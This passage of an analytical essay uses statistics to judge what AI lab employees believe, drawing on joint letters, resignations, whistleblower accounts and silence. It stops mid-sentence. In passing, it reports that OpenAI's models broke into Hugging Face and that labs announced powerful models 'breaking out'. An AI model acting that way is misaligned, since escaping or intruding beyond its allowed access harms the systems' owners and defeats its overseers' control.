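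Some employees may say nothing because they lack an opinion rather than bargaining power. Alignment researchers think about how AI could go wrong for a living, but a salesperson may have no view on whether anyone can control superintelligence. Comparing the named and anonymous criticism from senior and junior members of the same safety team would help to separate these explanations, because both groups have similar knowledge but different bargaining power.

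Scarce skills don't guarantee protection either. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning, and OpenAI's leaders said they had championed both men's voices. OpenAI dismissed them anyway, and colleagues with less standing may conclude that they are even easier to dismiss.

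## Joint statements signed by employees

An employee who would never criticise her lab alone may sign a letter with hundreds of colleagues, because a company cannot easily dismiss them all. Joint statements therefore include some of the people that resignation letters and interviews miss. They also let researchers calculate a signature rate, the number of employees who signed divided by the number who could have. For four well-known statements, that rate ranges from less than 1% to 97%.

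| Statement | Signers | Eligible staff | Signature rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for Altman's return, November 2023 | 747 at OpenAI | about 770 | 97% |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 4 current OpenAI staff | about 1,200 | 0.3% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 28 February 2026 | 93 at OpenAI | about 4,500 | 2% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, 28 February 2026 | 573 at Google | nearly 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | 533 at Anthropic | about 5,300 | 10% |
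| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | 330 at OpenAI | about 4,500 | 7% |

The headcounts are approximate, and some date from a few months before or after the statement.

### The letter for Altman's return

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By the end of Monday, almost all the staff had signed a letter to the board. They opened by praising their work on AI safety, but their demands concerned only who should run the company. They wanted every director to resign and Altman and Greg Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men were to lead, and Microsoft had promised them all jobs there. The number of signatures reached 738, out of about 770 employees, and later 747, and Altman returned within the week.

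Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told staff in a memo that Sam Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. The employees who signed the letter were therefore not taking a position on whether OpenAI handled its models safely.

They also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, roughly three times what the company had been worth earlier that year. Investors had little reason to pay that much for a company whose chief executive had gone and whose staff were threatening to follow him.

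One signature among hundreds was unlikely to save the share sale. If an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought her name raised the chance of a sale by 0.1 percentage points, signing was worth $2,000 to her. The sale still gave nearly everyone a sincere reason to want Altman back. An employee who signed for that reason was being honest about wanting him to return, but her signature is weak evidence of what she thought of him.

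Peer pressure can also make people sign for something they don't want, which is a form of preference falsification. In December 2023 an unnamed employee told Business Insider that long-serving staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on the Sunday night to urge them to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, gave a similar account on the TED AI Show podcast in 2024. She said employees had heard that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that people were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate. She also said that affection for their teams and belief in the work were among their motives. Toner was defending her own decision and the employee was anonymous, so these accounts make it likely that some people signed reluctantly but don't show how many.

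Some evidence also suggests sincere feeling. Many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X that weekend, though signing did not require it. The slogan expresses loyalty to colleagues at least as much as to Altman. Korbak and colleagues ended their October 2026 letter about being dismissed with the same words. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, later testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

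Sutskever himself signed the letter three days after that vote. He wrote on X that he regretted his part in the board's actions and wanted to reunite the company. He had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, and those worries probably did not all disappear over a weekend. Mira Murati also signed, despite the complaints in her 2022 memo. Both may have sincerely preferred Altman's return to the collapse of OpenAI.

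### How much support a high signature rate implies

Suppose that 95% of a lab's employees sign a letter. Call those who privately want what it demands supporters. The share of supporters among the staff depends on how readily each group signs:

support = (signature rate − non-supporters' signing rate) ÷ (supporters' signing rate − non-supporters' signing rate)

If 950 of a company's 1,000 employees sign a statement, the share who support it depends on how many non-supporters signed. If 98% of supporters and 80% of non-supporters signed, support is (0.95 − 0.80) ÷ (0.98 − 0.80), or 83%. If peer pressure is stronger and 90% of non-supporters signed, support is (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (0.98 − 0.90), or 63%, and about 340 of the 950 signatures came from non-supporters.

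At OpenAI, the signing rate was 97%. Assuming that 98% of supporters signed, we can estimate support from the signing rate among everyone else, as the three rows below show.

| Non-supporters who signed | Implied support for Altman's return |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 95% | 67% |

In all three estimates, most of the staff wanted Altman back. The letter is therefore good evidence of majority support, unless the pressure to sign was so strong that non-supporters signed almost as readily as supporters. It is much weaker evidence of how large the minority was, since the estimate of the minority in the last row is six times the one in the first.

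It is just as hard to infer the views of the roughly 23 OpenAI employees who did not sign. Some may have opposed Altman. Others may have been on leave, or may have wanted him back but disliked threatening to resign. Employees whose visas depended on their jobs had a particular reason to avoid that threat. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, about 15 of the 23 would be supporters, because supporters were such a large majority of the company.

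### Right to Warn

The Right to Warn letter appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to release most former employees from their nondisparagement agreements. Its signers wanted AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks and to let staff raise these risks openly. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail.

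Thirteen people signed.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

The Hill also listed Anthropic among the signers' employers because one signer, Neel Nanda, had worked there before moving to DeepMind. He was the only person to sign by name while still working at one of these labs, even though most of the other signers came from OpenAI.

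Only four of about 1,200 OpenAI employees signed, but this does not show that the others disagreed. The signers were complaining that employees could not safely criticise their companies. Few current employees would sign if the complaint was correct, because they would be afraid to, or if it was wrong and hardly anybody shared it. Many employees may also never have been asked to sign, since a group preparing a letter like this has good reason to approach only people it trusts.

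Platformer complained that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The signers wrote in their statement that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", which would explain the lack of detail. Outsiders could not check this explanation, because people with nothing specific to report could have written the same sentence.

### We Will Not Be Divided

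In February 2026, the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its models, and was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the employees wanted the companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

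On the evening of 26 February, the letter had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) puts the count two days later at 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The total reached 957 by 4 March, according to 김's *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo.

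The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that signers currently worked at Google or OpenAI but let them hide their names from the public, and about half did, according to Engadget. Hiding her name protects an employee from her manager only as long as the organisers keep it secret, so some employees who agreed with the statement may still have decided that signing was too risky.

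The signers hoped the letter would show employees what their colleagues thought. They wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Each new name also makes signing safer for the next person. The letter went from about 200 signers to 957 in six days. Many of the new signers probably already agreed with it but were waiting for others to sign first, or had not yet heard of it, so the increase doesn't mean that 750 people changed their minds about military AI that week.

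What signing implied also changed during those six days. On the Friday, Altman told staff that OpenAI would hold to the same limits as Anthropic, so an OpenAI employee who signed that afternoon was agreeing with her chief executive. By 4 March OpenAI had made its own deal with the department, and 김 describes the letter as a protest by employees who opposed that deal. But anyone who signed on 26 February did so before the deal existed, so it would be wrong to count all the OpenAI signers as critics of it.

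The signature rate at Google depends on who counts as eligible. The 573 signers were 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people at Alphabet, Google's parent company. If they had all worked at DeepMind, they would have been 10% of its roughly 5,600 staff. The true rate at DeepMind must be lower, but the total is not enough to calculate it.

Some employees of the two companies later backed Anthropic in a court filing. Fortune (2026) reported that they signed in a personal capacity.

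### Pacing the Frontier

The largest of the four statements, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. It does not ask any company to slow down immediately.

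akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It had 1,134 signers, of whom 267, or 24%, were anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the remaining 18 came from smaller or less closely involved companies. The total later rose to 1,386. By October, Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, or about 9% of a staff of 4,500.

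The signatories hold a wider range of jobs than the named critics inside the labs, who were nearly all technical researchers. Recruiters, account executives and a customer-support manager signed by name. This is consistent with signing being safer in numbers, but this statement was also unusually safe to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies once it was public.

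Employees at other companies had less encouragement to sign. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg described the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Meta declined CNN's request for comment on the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). A Meta engineer and an Anthropic engineer with the same opinions might therefore have made different choices about signing.

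An executive's signature can also create pressure to sign, since staff may want to please the person who decides on their promotion. That pressure can't have been very strong at Anthropic, where about 90% of the staff did not sign on the first day. An employee there who disagreed could leave the statement unsigned and still be in the majority, while at OpenAI in 2023 she would have been one of about two dozen who didn't sign.

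#### Comparing the labs

The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's signing rates depends heavily on the headcounts used. Andrew Trask divided slightly later signature counts by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) includes his results.

| Company | Trask's signers | LinkedIn headcount | Rate | Rate with the other headcounts |
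|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | at most 3.6% |

The last column uses headcounts of 5,300 for Anthropic (from its filing), 4,500 for OpenAI (from Palazzolo) and 5,600 for DeepMind (from Woo). Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's by LinkedIn's headcounts, but only about 1.3 times as likely by these. LinkedIn may include contractors and people who have left, while the 4,500 may be too low because OpenAI was hiring fast. The Google rate is a maximum because some signers worked outside DeepMind, such as in Google's cloud business.

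Even accurate signing rates would not measure concern about AI at each lab, because they also depend on how signatories were recruited. thezvi thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. A lab where a popular manager shares the link in a busy chat channel will produce more signatures than one where the manager does not share it.

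#### What the signers agreed on

People with very different views signed the same request. Seventy of the first-day signers (6%) left a public comment. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the US to keep its lead, and his colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

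In thezvi's view, the wording was intentionally vague so that people could sign without accepting a particular account of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, objected to the vagueness because he thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while many signers meant the end of humanity. A more explicit text would have revealed more about each signer's beliefs but attracted fewer signatures. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

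Not signing was just as ambiguous. An employee could decline because she thought the request too weak, thought it would help China, or distrusted any government with such tools. Others never saw it or never sign petitions. Under the formula, Anthropic's 10% signature rate is consistent with 80% support, if 12% of supporters and 2% of everyone else signed, or with 20% support, if half of supporters and nobody else signed. If hardly anyone signed without meaning it, at least roughly one in ten Anthropic employees wanted these tools built.

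### Using signatures against critical accounts

The letter in which 97% of OpenAI's employees called for Altman's return is poor evidence against Jan Leike's complaint, six months later, that safety had taken second place to products. Employees could have signed out of sincere loyalty to Altman, because he was a good fundraiser, because they were about to sell their shares, or because they feared the company would collapse, and still have agreed with Leike.

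The letter counts against the claim that most of OpenAI's staff in 2023 wanted Altman gone. Witnesses at the Musk trial who questioned his honesty may have been right about him, but they were not describing a workforce that wanted him gone. The letter is much weaker evidence of opinion in 2026. Even if all 770 employees from 2023 had stayed, they would make up only 17% of a staff of 4,500.

Readers may mistakenly count the signers of Pacing the Frontier as people accusing their employers. Swante Scholz of Google did write that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. But most of the other signers' comments blamed competition in general, and Jason Wolfe began his by agreeing with OpenAI's stated position. The Next Web reported that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies' leaders did not need government help, writing,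 "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers' answer was that no company could realistically slow down alone. An employee who accepts that answer may think her own lab is behaving as well as it can.

The list includes people who reached opposite conclusions about their employers. Amodei signed, and so did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Amodei's company six weeks later and said it was not acting responsibly. The OpenAI signatories included Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom the company dismissed, as well as David Robinson and two senior executives, Pachocki and Chen. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch signed while at Google and later left over its military work.

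The signatures support one part of what Coxon said, that automated AI research could outrun human control. More than a thousand people at the labs signed a statement calling this "a real risk", some of them anonymously, which suggests that his fear was not eccentric. The signatures don't help to decide whether Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, because nobody asked the signers about that.

A joint statement counts against a critic only if its text addresses what the critic claimed and employees can refuse to sign without their colleagues or managers finding out. Suppose a critic says that most of her colleagues think their lab breaks its published safety commitments. An independent organisation then invites every employee to secretly sign a statement that the lab keeps its commitments, and 80% do. If 90% of employees who believe the statement sign it, and 10% of those who don't believe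 it also sign, then about 88% of employees believe it, and the critic is almost certainly wrong about her colleagues. She could still be right that the lab broke a commitment, if she witnessed it and they did not.

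## Which claims depend on a representative sample

Showing that a lab broke a safety commitment takes different evidence from showing that most of its staff think it did. The first is an event claim, meaning a claim that a particular thing happened or that a particular document exists. One employee can establish an event claim by producing the document, even if she is not typical of her colleagues. The second is a prevalence claim, which is about how common a belief, experience or practice is across the company. Volunteers can't establish a prevalence claim, however many there are, unless readers understand how they came to volunteer.

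In the first example, ten of the twelve public speakers were critics. By the odds formula, that result fits both a lab where 20% of the staff are critics and critics are 20 times as likely as other staff to speak publicly, and a lab where 83% are critics and everyone is equally likely to speak. But if one of the twelve produced a memo ordering staff to skip a safety test, the memo would be equally good evidence of that order at either lab.

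### Claims about policies and decisions

Some claims, such as those about official policy, fall between these two kinds. One copy of a document such as a contract or handbook proves that a rule exists, but the rule may apply only to one country, team or year. How often managers follow the rule is a question of prevalence.

A claim about how a decision was made depends on the speaker's role in it. If three executives decided to shorten a test, a random sample of 50 employees from a lab of 5,000 would have a 3% chance of including any of them. Political scientists who reconstruct government decisions therefore seek out the participants, and Tansey (2007) argues in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* for choosing interviewees this way instead of at random. Participants know more about the decision than other people but have more reason to make themselves look good, so it helps to interview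 several who disagree.

### Six statements from the public record

| Statement | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit papers put departing employees' vested equity at risk | Event and official policy | The papers, and evidence that they were standard |
| Sam Altman knew about that threat before May 2024 | How a decision was made | Messages or testimony from people who prepared the papers with him |
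| Jan Leike: safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI | Partly decisions, partly prevalence | Budgets and deadlines, plus a staff survey |
| Gretchen Krueger, a departing policy researcher: OpenAI had to improve "policy enforcement" | Prevalence of a practice | A check of how often staff followed the rules |
| Jacob Coxon: the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Prevalence of a belief | A survey that specifies a probability and a date |
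| Samuel Marks, an Anthropic safety researcher: senior staff are generally more worried | Comparison of prevalence | The same survey, broken down by rank |

The claim about OpenAI's exit papers is the clearest example of one that doesn't need a representative sample. Former employees leaked the papers, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then quoted a spokesperson saying that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now. After that admission, it no longer mattered who had leaked the papers or whether the leakers were typical. What Altman knew is harder to establish, because his signature on related documents doesn't prove that he read them. One lawyer who had discussed that language with him could settle the matter, but polling the whole staff about his honesty would not help much.

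Leike co-led a team, so he was well placed to know what OpenAI's leaders had refused it, but he had no special knowledge of the habits of product engineers he never worked with. Krueger shared his concerns and added others about accountability, transparency and documentation. According to Gizmodo, she insisted that these concerns were not "narrow, speculative, or disconnected". Her complaint was about how well OpenAI enforced its rules in general, and a single broken rule would show only that enforcement was imperfect, as it is at any company.

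### What Coxon claimed about his colleagues

As Mills reported, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He did not say how many of them believe this. In *Gambling with our lives*, Huamani (2026) paraphrased this as a warning that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life. In the same article, Senator Bernie Sanders attributed a similar view to "the very people building this technology", also without saying how many.

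The version with "some" needs only a few honest examples. Evan Hubinger comes close to being one, but he put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon's deadline was about 2030. The word "could" is also vague, since someone who thinks the chance is 1% might agree with Coxon's sentence.

A claim that most AI lab employees are privately afraid would need a survey, and Coxon's evidence is much weaker than that. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He can testify to those conversations. But The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports Marks's view that more senior employees are generally more worried. If Marks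 is right, the people Coxon heard were more frightened than the average employee. Coxon also cannot have meant everyone, because he said that "many" OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes, according to the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*.

Several journalists objected that Coxon had offered no proof. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. That is a fair objection to Coxon's charge that the companies were acting irresponsibly. But screenshots of a few conversations would not have shown what most AI developers believe, although a leaked staff survey might have.

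David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's stock market listing must wait until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. An investigator can check specific events, such as whether a company skipped a test, but Coxon's post described few of them.

### True stories in a misleading collection

Selection matters less for a claim that a single event happened than for a claim about how common such events are, but it still determines which events the public hears about. Thousands of employees see thousands of decisions, and newspapers report only the most striking ones.

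Suppose two labs each make 2,000 safety decisions a year. The first handles 20 of them badly and the second 200. Reporters publish the ten worst stories from each lab, all of them accurate. The second lab's stories will probably be somewhat worse, since they are the worst of 200 rather than 20, but a reader who compares the two sets of stories will miss most of the tenfold difference in how many decisions the labs handled badly.

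Aviation has decades of experience with this problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report incidents. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days. It warns that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", although they can be very effective for identifying hazards. Some people have never heard of the system, some groups have more reason than others to use it, and how serious an incident seems affects whether anyone reports it.

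In its early days, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month. By 2023 it received 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. That increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. Annual reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, but this doesn't show that the remaining flights were safer.

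Nolan (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files", a collection in which two non-profit watchdogs used legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts to question OpenAI's commitment to safety. Because the watchdogs were looking for problems, every entry could be true and the collection still would not show how often OpenAI handled similar decisions well.

Even an honest witness can be wrong about an event. NASA tells users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports it receives. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. An engineer who remembers her managers cutting a test from four weeks to one may have the numbers wrong too, and the lab's test logs would be better evidence than her memory.

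### Several accounts from one group

Five accounts from one team or group of friends are not five independent observations. The colleagues have the same manager and the same grievances, and they discuss them over lunch. Statisticians estimate the effect on an average with this formula:

effective number of people = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's opinions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, five teammates provide about as much evidence of the company's average opinion as 1.7 employees with unrelated opinions. Twenty teammates provide only as much as 1.9 such employees, and no number of teammates would provide more than two would. The formula corrects only for the teammates' similarity, so if they all volunteered, the selection effect remains.

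The support for an event claim depends on how each person knows about the event. If five colleagues each read the memo about the skipped test, they are five witnesses to its existence, though they may share a reason to exaggerate its importance. If only one read it and told the other four, there is one witness. NASA's analysts combine reports about the same event into a single record. A reader of "The OpenAI Files" should likewise count an article and an entry based on it as one account.

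Lichtenberg names three colleagues who publicly backed Coxon after his resignation: Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Each is a good source on his own beliefs. But all three are safety researchers at Anthropic who were responding to the same post, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the company's recruiters or accountants think.

Lichtenberg also describes information cascades, in which people who see many others endorse a claim copy the group instead of relying on their own judgment. Each person may be behaving reasonably, but the later endorsements add almost no new information. Statements people made before they could have read each other's are more valuable, especially if they contain details the others lack.

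### What silence shows

Readers sometimes reason that if a lab had a serious problem, somebody would have said so. That argument is stronger when more people would know about the problem and when each of them is more likely to speak.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a certain problem. If it does, 50 employees would know, and each would independently have a 2% chance of speaking publicly. The chance that none of them speaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Among 1,000 such labs, about 300 would have the problem, and nobody would speak at about 109 of those. Nobody would speak at the other 700 either, assuming no one invents a problem. About 109 of the 809 silent labs would therefore have the problem, so if nobody at a lab speaks, the reader's estimate should fall from 30% to about 13%.

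| Employees who would know | Chance that none speaks if the problem exists | Chance that the problem exists, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 | 36% | 13% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.7% |

Employees' silence is therefore fairly good evidence against a problem that hundreds of them would see, such as a company-wide order to ignore safety rules, but almost no evidence against one that only five executives know about.

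The calculation assumes that each person decides independently. That assumption fails if a contract binds everyone, a dismissal frightens a whole team, or everyone waits for someone else to speak first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 50 employees have signed an agreement that stops them from speaking at all, and that otherwise each would speak with probability 4%. An employee picked at random still has a 2% chance of speaking, but the chance that all 50 stay silent rises from 36% to 56%, and the reader's estimate should fall only to 19%. If the reader knows that all 50 have signed, their silence is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 30%.

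OpenAI's exit papers show how badly an inference from employees' silence can fail if it assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. The provision about cancelling equity dated from 2019, but the public did not learn of it until May 2024. One term of the agreement forbade the people who signed it to mention it. If 500 people had signed and each had independently had a 2% chance of revealing the papers, the chance that nobody would do so was about 1 in 24,000. A reader who trusted that calculation would have been almost certain, wrongly, that no such agreement existed.

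### "They are only disgruntled former staff, so ignore them"

This argument has three premises: the critics have left, they are resentful, and a resentful person's statements are worthless.

Some of the critics have not left their labs. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were working at Anthropic when they backed Coxon, and Stanciuc points out that Hubinger's post was a description of the work by the person responsible for it, not "a disgruntled exit". The Next Web reports that Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, also wrote that the industry needed to slow down.

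Resentment is a more reasonable suspicion, since Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of the whistleblowing cases they studied. But an employee may be angry because of what she saw, in which case her anger is no reason to doubt her account. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which would be an odd admission from someone seeking revenge.

Statements from someone who really is resentful can still be evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab skipped a test, and a resentful former employee then says that it did. If he would report a real case 60% of the time and invent one 10% of the time, the reader's estimate should rise to 72%. If he had no grudge and would invent a case only 2% of the time, it should rise to 93%. The grudge weakens his account but doesn't make it worthless. His resentment hardly matters if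 he also produces a genuine memo.

The argument is stronger against claims about how common a view is among staff, because a resentful former employee is a poor guide to what his colleagues think. But a contented one isn't representative either, so a reader who discounts Coxon's claims about staff opinion should also discount Calvin French-Owen's impression, in his friendly essay about OpenAI, that his colleagues meant well.

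### "So many have left in protest that the culture must be bad"

Representative Lori Trahan made a milder version of this argument when she supported a bill to oversee advanced AI. According to The Next Web, she wrote that safety researchers were resigning, powerful models were breaking out of their labs and companies were racing ahead anyway. Her claim about breakouts is an event claim, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such incidents themselves, but her claim about resignations needs more careful interpretation.

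"So many" needs a comparison. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement at the leading labs since 2023. One earlier example, the Pacing the Frontier petition, was signed mostly by people who had not resigned. By comparison, OpenAI alone would have lost about 220 people in a single year at its usual turnover rate.

Not everyone on lists of departed employees left in protest. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* lists Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov as recent leavers, but Sutskever's farewell was friendly and OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner. All four had also worked on superalignment, so their departures are not four independent judgments of the company.

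Even a large number of genuine protests would not show that a lab's culture was bad. If employees at one lab can attack their employer without fear and employees at another cannot, the first lab may have more public protests even though its culture is better. Former employees may also be describing a team that no longer exists, or a company that has since changed its rules.

The rate at which employees leave is better evidence than a list of those who left. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of the 30 people in OpenAI's AGI safety group left within months in 2024. At the company's usual rate, about five would have left in a whole year. Chance is an unlikely explanation even if his numbers are slightly off, although one resignation may have prompted another. This is good evidence that something was driving people out of that group. A researcher would need to know whether other teams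 were losing people at a similar rate and for similar reasons before extending the conclusion to the rest of OpenAI.

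## Estimating opinion across a lab from the people who spoke

An outsider estimating what share of a lab's staff are critics usually has data only from employees who chose to speak. Statisticians have several methods for this problem, and those that give more precise answers require stronger assumptions. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) named this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the result.

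The lab from the first example is a test case for each method. Of its 1,000 staff, 10 critics and 2 others spoke publicly. Critics make up 20% of the staff, but the person making the estimate doesn't know that.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski, an economist, begins by assuming nothing about the people whose answers are missing. If all 988 silent employees are content, the ten critics who spoke are the lab's only critics, or 1% of the staff. If all 988 are critics, the lab has 998 critics, or 99.8%. The true figure must lie between the two.

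That range rules out almost nothing, but people can accept it even if they disagree about other things. Its width equals the share of staff who said nothing, here 98.8 percentage points. At least 800 of the 1,000 employees would have to speak to narrow it to 20 points.

Epidemiologists faced the same arithmetic early in the Covid-19 pandemic. By 6 April 2020 Italy had tested about 1.2% of its population, or 12 in 1,000. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, showed that with so few people tested, the results alone revealed almost nothing about how many Italians had caught the virus. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which hardly anyone would dispute, since doctors were mostly testing people with symptoms or a known contact. With that assumption and a rough allowance for false negatives, they put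 Italy's infection rate between 0.3% and 51%.

The equivalent assumption at the lab is that critics are at least as likely to speak as everyone else. Critics then make up no larger a share of the silent staff than of the speakers, which narrows the range for the whole lab to between 1% and 83%. If critics are instead less likely to speak than their colleagues, the range is 83% to 99.8%. So anyone who thinks fear has made this lab's critics less likely to speak than their colleagues must also think that more than four in five of its staff are critics.

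The 83% limit depends on classifying the speakers correctly. If the two speakers who seemed content were hiding serious objections, as Ilya Sutskever may have been in his friendly farewell to OpenAI, the limit would rise to 100%.

### Assuming a ratio of speaking rates

A narrower answer requires an assumption about how much more likely critics are to speak. The odds formula works backwards for this purpose. The odds among the speakers are 10 to 2, or 5, and dividing them by the ratio of the speaking rates gives the odds among the staff. Expressed as a share, that is:

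critics' share of staff = 5 ÷ (5 + ratio)

| Critics' speaking rate ÷ others' speaking rate | Critics' share of staff |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 495 | 1% |

The last row reproduces Manski's lower limit, since the ratio reaches 495 only if all ten critics at the lab spoke.

The table is most useful for finding the ratio at which a claim fails. The claim that most of the staff are critics, for example, is true only if critics are less than five times as likely to speak as other staff. A reader who is confident that critics are at least ten times as likely to speak can reject the claim without knowing the exact ratio.

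Manski and Molinari criticise the common practice of filling such tables with one answer for each of several strong, unrealistic assumptions and leaving readers to pick one. Nobody has a good reason to believe that the ratio at a lab is exactly 20, so it is more defensible to argue that it lies between two values and report the full range of resulting answers.

With so few speakers, misclassifying even one can also change the estimate substantially. If the ratio is 20 but one of the ten critics is really a contented employee who wrote a gloomy post about AI, the estimate falls from 20% to 13%. If instead one of the two contented speakers is a critic, the estimate rises to 35%.

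### Evidence that could narrow the ratio

Strong evidence would come from a group whose opinions were recorded before any of them spoke publicly. A lab that runs confidential staff surveys could check which respondents later criticised it in public, although employees would have reason to fear such a check. A survey of a random sample of staff would be better still, because it would measure the share of critics directly and also give the ratio.

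Dividing the ten critics who spoke by the rate at which critics speak gives the total number of critics, however often contented staff speak. In the surveys of ordinary American workers, between 31% and 65% of those who knew of misconduct reported it, many of them only to a manager. If the lab's critics spoke publicly at those rates, there would be between 15 and 32 of them. Speaking publicly is harder than telling a manager, so the true number is probably higher. An upper limit is harder to find because it requires a minimum speaking rate, which nobody has measured for critics at a lab. A minimum of 2% would mean at most 500 critics.

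Court cases have also revealed objections that Mira Murati and Sutskever had not voiced publicly. But lawyers choose their witnesses, so these cases don't show how many critics stay silent. If lawyers questioned a random sample of senior staff, the share of critics in it who had already spoken publicly would be a fair estimate of the share among all senior critics.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how far a sample's average can stray from the population's. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error is always the product of three terms:

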